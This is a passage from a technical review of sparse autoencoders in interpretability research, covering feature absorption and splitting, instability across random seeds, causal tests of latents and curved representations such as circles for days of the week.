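| 2,048, k = 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072, k = 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" take over most of those words, and their directions also contain part of the direction for "a". In the widest SAE, the general latent again covers nearly everything, and the four specific latents are also present.

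Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for latents that combine several atomic features. Suppose a family of features consists of "pet", "cat" and "dog". A single latent has to mix all three and fires for every pet. With two latents, the best choice is one for "pet and cat" and one for "pet and dog", which leaves no latent for pets in general. With three, each feature can have its own. On this account, narrow latents are often combinations, as Till said, but a wider dictionary can get closer to the model's features, as Bricken and colleagues said.

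The parents may return because of the larger k rather than the greater width. The two rose together, and when Peng and colleagues also used k = 128 in the narrower SAEs, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too small a k may be the main cause of splitting, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too low an L0 produces mixed latents.

The value of k matters so much because a small k can favor latents that mix features. Suppose "pet" and "cat" have perpendicular directions and independent strengths, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the SAE can use only one active latent for the pair, the best choice is a latent halfway between them, which has an average squared error of 0.083, compared with 0.33 for a latent for "pet" alone. If the SAE can use two active latents, separate latents for "pet" and "cat" have no error.

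### Why other theory predicts unstable hierarchies

Dorrell's results seem to contradict this. Under an L1 penalty, a faithful parent and child are unstable, because they fail the convex-hull condition, and splitting continues until there is one latent per ray. Both sets of proofs can be right, because they make different assumptions:

| | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | L1 penalty on values | Limit of K active latents |
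| Width | Any width, including unlimited | Fewer latents than features |
| Data | Any finite dataset | Exact sparse sums with freely varying strengths |
| Solution | A local optimum | Error within a constant factor of the best |
| Standard for firing | No exact nesting | F1 above a chosen level |

The sparsity measure makes the most difference. Partial absorption lowers L1 but not the number of active latents. Absorption corresponds to a negative t in the family's equation. Peng and colleagues let a child be much stronger than its parent, so p + tq would sometimes have to be negative, which the SAE does not allow. In the absorption examples with equal or proportional strengths, p + tq never becomes negative, so the parent's latent can shrink to zero without any error.

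It also matters how accurately a latent must fire to count as recovering its feature. A few exceptions to the nesting are enough to satisfy Dorrell's condition. If the parent's latent misses 5% of the inputs on which it should fire and has no false positives, its F1 score is 0.97. One dictionary can therefore satisfy Dorrell's condition and count as recovering both parent and child.

The disagreement about endless splitting comes mostly from different assumptions about the data. With a finite dataset and an unlimited dictionary, every ray can have its own latent. Under the richness condition there are infinitely many rays, so a finite dictionary can't have a latent for each, and it can't reconstruct all the inputs with fewer than K active. The penalties also differ, because L1 rewards every shorter path, while a limit of K latents gives no reward for using fewer than K.

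The experimental evidence still conflicts. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries on language models, including in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, while Peng and colleagues expect general latents to return if both width and k are large enough. Peng and colleagues used whole-text embeddings and suggest residual streams as a natural next test. Measuring absorption in residual streams at a fixed, fairly high k would help resolve the conflict.

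The two sides may also want different things from a dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that one must specify what the dictionary should recover before calling a merged latent a recovery error. A latent that combines "pet" and "cat" is an error if the target is the atomic features, but a good solution if the target is the shortest L1 path.

### Failures of the ideal objective

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find narrower conditions for recovery in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They conclude that standard SAEs generally fail to recover features unless the features are extremely sparse. In that limit, almost every non-empty input contains a single feature. An encoder that uses the feature directions themselves then works perfectly if no two directions have a positive dot product, because the ReLU removes all the interference, as it did for the three directions at 120°. At most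 2n directions in n dimensions can satisfy this condition, so a layer with 768 dimensions could hold only 1,536 such features. Cui and colleagues note that TopK and JumpReLU can also handle some positive interference.

*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that the best solutions recover the true features under its conditions, which supports the hope that better training would remove the remaining failures. However, *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) traces several failures to the objective itself. These failures would occur even without limits from the encoder, the optimiser or the amount of data.

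Its analysis measures how much of the data, or of the remaining error, extends beyond the sparsity threshold in a given direction. A small example shows how this can favor merging features. Suppose two perpendicular features have value 1 when present. Each appears alone on 8% of inputs, and both appear together on 2%. We ignore the decoder's offset and choose the first latent under an L1 penalty. If an input has projection s onto the latent's direction, the latent lowers the loss by (s − λ/2)² whenever s exceeds λ/2.

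| | Latent along one feature | Latent halfway between them |
|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in loss, λ = 0.2 | 0.081 | 0.094 |
| Average reduction in loss, λ = 1 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

With the weaker penalty, the merged direction is better, even though the features usually appear separately. A stronger penalty gives less weight to the merged latent's weak readings on inputs with only one feature, and the pure direction becomes slightly better.

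The first choice also changes what is left for later latents to reconstruct. In the paper's analysis, this causes absorption and leads different random seeds to produce different dictionaries. Recovering a direction is again separate from recovering a firing pattern, and the two coincide only under special conditions, such as when inputs with a single feature dominate. A one-layer encoder may also be unable to approximate the ideal rule for when a latent should fire, because it computes only a weighted sum followed by a ReLU.

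Training may also stop short of the optimum that theory describes. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) studies this gap by fitting 3,300 SAEs to synthetic data, varying how nested the features are, the penalty strength and the dictionary size.

### The right directions with the wrong values

Even a perfect dictionary doesn't guarantee correct feature values. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (Fumero, 2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the error in the latents' values. The upper bound depends on how much the dictionary's directions overlap and how many features are present. The lower bound comes from instability when the encoder and decoder are applied in turn.

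The directions at 120° illustrate both sources of error. When features 1 and 2 are both present with value 1, an encoder that uses the correct directions gives each a value of 0.5 because of interference. If we decode these values and encode the result again, each falls to 0.25, and another round gives 0.125, even though the dictionary is exactly right. Restricted isometry doesn't prevent this error, because it guarantees only that different codes give different vectors, not that a single pass through an encoder will find the right code.

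*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* proposes an extra training term that encourages the latents to be self-consistent. The term requires no changes to the architecture of existing SAEs, and it improved the recovery of latent values on synthetic and real datasets.

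## Whether the latents match the units a model uses

Suppose a dictionary has a latent that seems to represent Arabic script. Three claims about it need separate evidence: that another training run would find the same latent, that it fires on the text people call Arabic, and that the network uses its direction when processing Arabic. Principal component analysis finds the same directions every time it runs on the same data, but people can rarely name a concept that matches them. A latent with an accurate label can also lie along a direction that later layers don't use. Shi and colleagues use a finer scale with six levels, from showing that some decoder can read a property from the activations to showing that an account of the computation predicts the effects of new interventions.

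### Different seeds, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. For a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. Latents also varied with the seed across three language models and two datasets. L1 SAEs were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

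The likely reason is the same as for Delisle and Tan's result with a small L1 term. An L1 penalty can be lower for one of two equally accurate codes, while the TopK objective is the same for both. An L0 penalty is also the same for codes with equal numbers of active latents. JumpReLU SAEs, which are trained with an L0 penalty, might therefore be about as unstable as TopK SAEs, but this is a prediction from the objective, not a measurement.

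Narrower dictionaries agree much better. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different seeds, and 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Width probably explains much of the gap between 94% and 30%, since Peng and colleagues also found that agreement between seeds fell as their dictionaries grew, but the studies also used different models.

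Unstable latents seem to matter less to the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupied low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared from run to run.

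A subspace can be stable across training runs even when its latents are not. Suppose part of the activation vector varies over a plane, with every direction equally common. One SAE could cover the plane with latents pointing up, down, left and right, and another with four latents along the diagonals. Both reconstruct equally well with the same average L0 and L1, so which one training finds depends on the starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect in synthetic data, where SAEs recovered a known subspace but not the individual features within it.

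Suvorikova and colleagues also traced much of the disagreement to weak latents. They compared the firing patterns of SAEs trained from different seeds on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, and ranked the latents by energy, or average squared activation. The strongest latents, which held half of the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the disagreement, while the weakest, which held a tenth, accounted for 28–40%. The disagreement among weak latents still matters to someone looking for a rare concept, because its latent is likely to have low energy.

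Researchers can also make training runs agree by accident. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Brzozowski and Chung of archetypal SAEs, which have a reputation for stability. The runs agreed because they all started from the same dictionary. When the starting points were independent, the design had no advantage.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units can't be broken into smaller parts. To test completeness, they moved latents between SAEs trained on the same activations, which they call stitching. This works because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one vector per latent, so a latent's contribution can be added to another SAE's sum. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

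Adding a latent from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one usually reduced the smaller one's error if none of its existing latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the new one. In those cases, the new latent supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If a similar latent was already there, the error usually rose because the stitched SAE represented the same thing twice. For example, if the correct value along a direction is 1 and two copies of a latent each contribute 1, the reconstruction contains 2. These latents had to replace their counterparts instead. Leask and colleagues alternated additions and replacements to turn the 768-latent SAE into ones with 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and finally 12,288 latents. On average, each step reduced the error.

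A small dictionary can be expected to be incomplete, but some latents in the larger dictionaries also resembled several latents in the smaller ones. We would expect this if wider dictionaries learned combinations, such as one latent for blue squares instead of separate latents for blue and for squares.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke the direction of an "Einstein" latent into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". According to Shi and colleagues, a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents explained 55% of the variance in the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 latents, using about four of its latents for each direction.

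The meta-SAE leaves nearly half the variance unexplained, and it uses only the latents' directions, not when they fire or what they do. The direction for "Einstein" would contain part of the direction for "scientist" if the SAE had merged separate features, as Till argued, but also if the model had a separate feature for Einstein and stored it near related ones, which is closer to Bricken and colleagues' view. The experiment is good evidence that these latents are not canonical, but it doesn't establish what the model's own units are. Peng and colleagues' evidence that many latents persist as width grows suggests that the problem also affects some latents more than others.

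### Adding an adjective

Latents can also be unstable from one prompt to the next. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) reason that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents represent separate properties, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They tested this with 200 sequences of phrases, placing up to five adjectives before a noun and recording which latents were active on the noun. Typically 20–60% of the noun's original latents switched off, and the share grew as they added adjectives.

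A TopK SAE cannot pass this test if it already uses all k places, because every new latent has to replace an old one. But the main results, on Gemma 3 270M, come from a JumpReLU SAE, which has no such limit, so a fixed budget is not the only cause of failure. Absorption probably isn't the main cause either, since Matryoshka SAEs showed broadly similar losses. Bolik and colleagues did not systematically test BatchTopK or Gated SAEs.

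Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to the preceding layers and found that about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active in those earlier layers. About 80% of these had a pre-activation on the noun that was near zero, not clearly negative, which looks more like a signal fading below a threshold than active suppression. In a toy model with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs kept the old latents when features combined.

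The overlap between the latents active for a category and those active for its members also had almost no correlation with human ratings of typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The model's activation vectors reflect typicality poorly too, so the SAE may be reproducing a real difference between the model and people. Overlap between latents worked slightly less well for sorting words into categories than cosine similarity between the original activation vectors.

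### Labels, probes and random controls

A plausible label is weak evidence that a latent matches a human concept. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that scored highest along a direction. They found a pattern in 80% of cases for single coordinates and 82% for random directions, but only 14% for random sets of sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in activation space, so the top examples for almost any direction have something in common.

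High scores on automated tests are also not good evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues also describe, trained SAEs while freezing the encoder or decoder at its random starting weights, or keeping the decoder directions close to them. Training still adjusted the remaining weights and the thresholds, so these controls were not entirely random, but they scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 compared with 0.90 on automated interpretability, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a classifier using one latent.

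Board games allow a better test because the correct properties are known. In a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs trained on a chess-playing transformer scored up to 0.48 on coverage, which measures how well single latents detect properties of the board. SAEs trained on the same transformer with random weights scored 0.11. The latents therefore pick up something the network learned. But linear probes trained on labelled positions scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed much of the information available in the activations.

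Even here, simple cues can inflate a score. At an early layer where probes found little information about the board, the researchers could apparently reconstruct it from latents with a score of 0.52. When they excluded pieces still on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01.

Probing also tests whether latents are useful. Latents are computed from the activation vector, so they cannot add information, but they might make the relevant direction easier to find when labels are few or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested such probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. According to Shi and colleagues, probes on SAE latents did best on some datasets but did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations in all four situations. Combining SAE probes with standard methods gave no consistent improvement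 over the standard methods alone.

Wu and colleagues (2025) also found that supervised methods performed better in a comparison on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models. In a September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues still recommend these methods as strong baselines for detecting concepts chosen in advance.

### What later layers do with a direction

An ordinary SAE trains only on activation vectors, so its training doesn't take into account what the rest of the network does with them. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. Losing half of the variance along the first adds 50 times as much squared error as losing all of it along the second, even if later layers read only the second.

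Shi and colleagues describe a result that Gurnee and colleagues reported from a real model in 2026. Gurnee and colleagues found directions that affect how likely the model is to produce each word, now or later in the text, and used up to 16 of them to approximate the model's vector for a concept. The approximation typically captured only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When they swapped this small part for another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder instead. An SAE trained on squared error could lose the small part with little increase in its training loss, but whether trained SAEs do lose it is an open question.

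The same gap affects comparisons between latents. Suvorikova and colleagues define the causal similarity of two latents by comparing how the model's output changes when each is removed. If the later layers are linear,

causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine between the transformed directions

where "transformed" means after the later layers have acted on them. Take the directions (0.95, 0.31) and (0.95, −0.31). Their cosine similarity is about 0.8, enough to count as a match in most studies. But if later layers read only the second coordinate, the two latents have opposite effects.

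One remedy is to include the later layers in training. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun and colleagues (2024) feed the SAE's reconstruction through the rest of the model and penalise changes in the final output. At one site, the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while a version whose training included later layers used two.

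Matching only the output also has a drawback, because different internal states can lead to the same output. SAEs trained this way learned different latents from different random seeds, although their overall results hardly changed. A variant also trained to match the activations of later layers learned latents that were more consistent across seeds. Training on the output can therefore remove latents the model doesn't need without uniquely determining the rest.

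A model's computation can also bypass the latents through the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. According to Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that deleting these errors from the residual stream severely disrupted their account of a model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer model with 10 million latents and found that 39% of the influence they traced from input to output passed through such errors.

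### Latents that point the right way but never fire

Bal also tested causal effects in the toy network used to measure shrinkage, which represents 22 of its 32 features well. For each feature, Bal found the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring its sign, and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine was at least 0.90. Bal then presented the feature by itself, set the latent to zero and measured the effect on the network's output. A well-trained TopK SAE with k = 4 recovered all 22 features. Two of the matching latents had cosine similarities above 0.999 but never fired in 500 inputs.

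The paper's abstract gives a much more alarming figure of 77% (17 of the 22 best matches) for a poorly performing SAE with k = 13. Only one of the 17 had a cosine above 0.90, so the SAE had not recovered most of these features in the first place. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control of the computation, the k = 13 SAE recovered 18 features, and 3 of the matching latents never fired. The earlier SAEs with k = 13 had recovered only about a tenth of the features, so the result depends heavily on the run.

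The two failures in the good SAE occur because the toy network stores some features in opposite directions, a and −a. Before the ReLU, a latent along a has a value of 1 when the first feature is present and −1 when the second is. The ReLU turns −1 into 0, so the latent fires only for the first feature, even though it matches both almost perfectly if signs are ignored. Bal could still raise the second feature in the output by forcing the latent to a negative value, which the encoder can never produce. A latent can therefore be useful for steering a feature that it can't detect.

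Bal concludes that the SAE learned a single latent for each such pair. But one non-negative latent can't reconstruct both directions, so if the SAE reconstructs the second feature, some other latent or combination of latents must do so. A matching rule that kept the sign might have found it. This weakens the case that good SAEs contain inert latents, but not the general point that a latent's direction and its firing need separate tests.

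The other cause Bal identifies is competition, in which a latent has a suitable direction but other latents keep it out of the top k. This suggests that the sparsity rule matters, but Bal ran the toy interventions only on TopK SAEs. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs would have the same problem with opposite directions, since they also allow only non-negative values. They don't rank latents, but a latent can still stay below its threshold.

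Karvonen and colleagues compared sparsity rules on RAVEL, which tests edits to facts about entities, but the frozen controls make those scores hard to interpret. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues' constrained SAEs scored 0.73, and trained SAEs scored 0.72. SAEs with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained SAEs on a more demanding test, which involves editing the names in sentences like those about Alice and Bob.

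Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven latents never fired. Seven is too few to estimate a rate. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Each concept's direction came from only a few prompts, so this may reflect a fault in the directions rather than in the dictionary.

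### Circles and other curved sets

Even a perfectly trained SAE will describe a feature strangely if the feature isn't a single direction. Suppose a feature can be anywhere on a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular axes describe the circle completely, but a non-negative SAE needs four latents to cover them, and usually two are active at once. If only one latent may be active, four evenly spaced latents lose 18% of the squared length on average. A wider dictionary can divide the circle more finely, which reduces the loss to 2.3% with 12 latents and 0.6% with 24.

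If a model represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle, seven latents, one for each day, would be enough to reconstruct them exactly with an L0 of 1. Each latent would have a correct and obvious label. But the list of active latents would not show that the days form a circle, which the model might use to work out the day three days after Friday.

It is less clear whether models compute with these circles. Engels and colleagues (2025) found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Shi and colleagues report that replacing only the part of the activations in the circle's plane reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. This shows that the plane carries the relevant information, but not that the model performs a rotation in it. GPT-2 small also has clear circles, yet it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. Shi and colleagues also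 cite a 2026 study by Prieto and colleagues, who produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. The circle therefore need not be a single two-dimensional feature.

Bhalla and colleagues (2026) examined how five kinds of SAE represent curved sets in Llama-3.1-8B. They had to combine far more latents than a set has dimensions before the explained variance stopped rising. For calendar years, most dictionaries learned some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. These latents are easy to label, but a researcher who looks at them one at a time could miss the larger structure. Statistics on which latents fire together identified the groups representing colors, days and temperatures better than similarity between the latents' directions did.

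Dooms and colleagues change the latents themselves. Instead of w·x, their simplest latent computes (w·x)², which is large on both sides of zero. Adding two of these for perpendicular directions gives

(w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²

which has the same value everywhere on a circle in that plane. One latent can therefore detect the whole circle, though its value does not indicate the position on it. Combined latents of this kind lowered reconstruction error in language models. Versions with different assumptions about shape learned different dictionaries but recovered the same subspace, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found with ordinary SAEs from different seeds.

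### Variables that are nearly always present

Sparse dictionary learning is also based on the assumption that most features are absent from most inputs. Dorrell cites a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues that found latents active on 10–50% of inputs in SAEs for Gemma 2. These latents came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The pairs disappeared when the SAE's latents could take negative values, which suggests that each pair was one signed variable that a non-negative code had split in two.

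An example shows why the split lowers L1. Suppose a variable is equally often −2, −1, 1 and 2. If the decoder's offset is −2, one latent can represent the variable with the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, which average 2. If the offset is 0, two opposite latents can represent it with the values 2, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.5. In general, the best offset under a weak penalty is the median. If the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, the median is the minimum, and one latent is enough. Otherwise two are better, and each fires at most half the time, as Sun and colleagues observed.

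Dorrell proves this for an L1 penalty, but the pairs in Gemma 2 appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. An L0 penalty can have a similar effect. Inputs within √λ of the offset need no active latent, so if most values lie near the middle, the loss is lowest with the offset there and a latent on each side. TopK has no such penalty, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it.

Two latents with opposite directions may represent more and less of one quantity, or they may represent two different features, as they do in Bal's toy network. The directions look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we would need to know whether later layers use the latents as one quantity or as unrelated facts.

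### How much of this is the dictionary's fault

Several of these failures may come from poor settings rather than the idea of sparse features. Setting L0 too low mixes features together, and Peng and colleagues' general latents returned when k was larger. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, classifiers trained on latents did best at an L0 of around 200, so probing results from sparser dictionaries may understate how well these classifiers can perform.

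The training method can affect how many features an SAE recovers, even when the width and L0 are right. In one synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, with as many latents as features, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered almost none. All of the features were directions, so a violation of the linear representation hypothesis can't explain the failure.

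Better settings are less likely to help with curved features, because adding latents only divides a circle more finely. Shi and colleagues point out that neither kind of failure is evidence against superposition. Absorption, for example, occurs even when the features have perpendicular directions and there is no superposition.

Imperfect latents can still be useful for discovery. The probing studies used concepts chosen in advance, so they did not test whether an SAE can suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to insecure code, flattery and deception, and forcing some of them to be active changed the model's output to match. These were selected successes, with the strength of the interventions adjusted by hand. But for discovery, a latent only has to suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can then test with a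 probe or an intervention.

For this purpose, differences between seeds can even help, since another run may find something new. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Enumerative safety is harder because it requires a complete list of features. If a dictionary has no latent for deception, the model may still represent deception in a direction that another seed or a larger width would have found.
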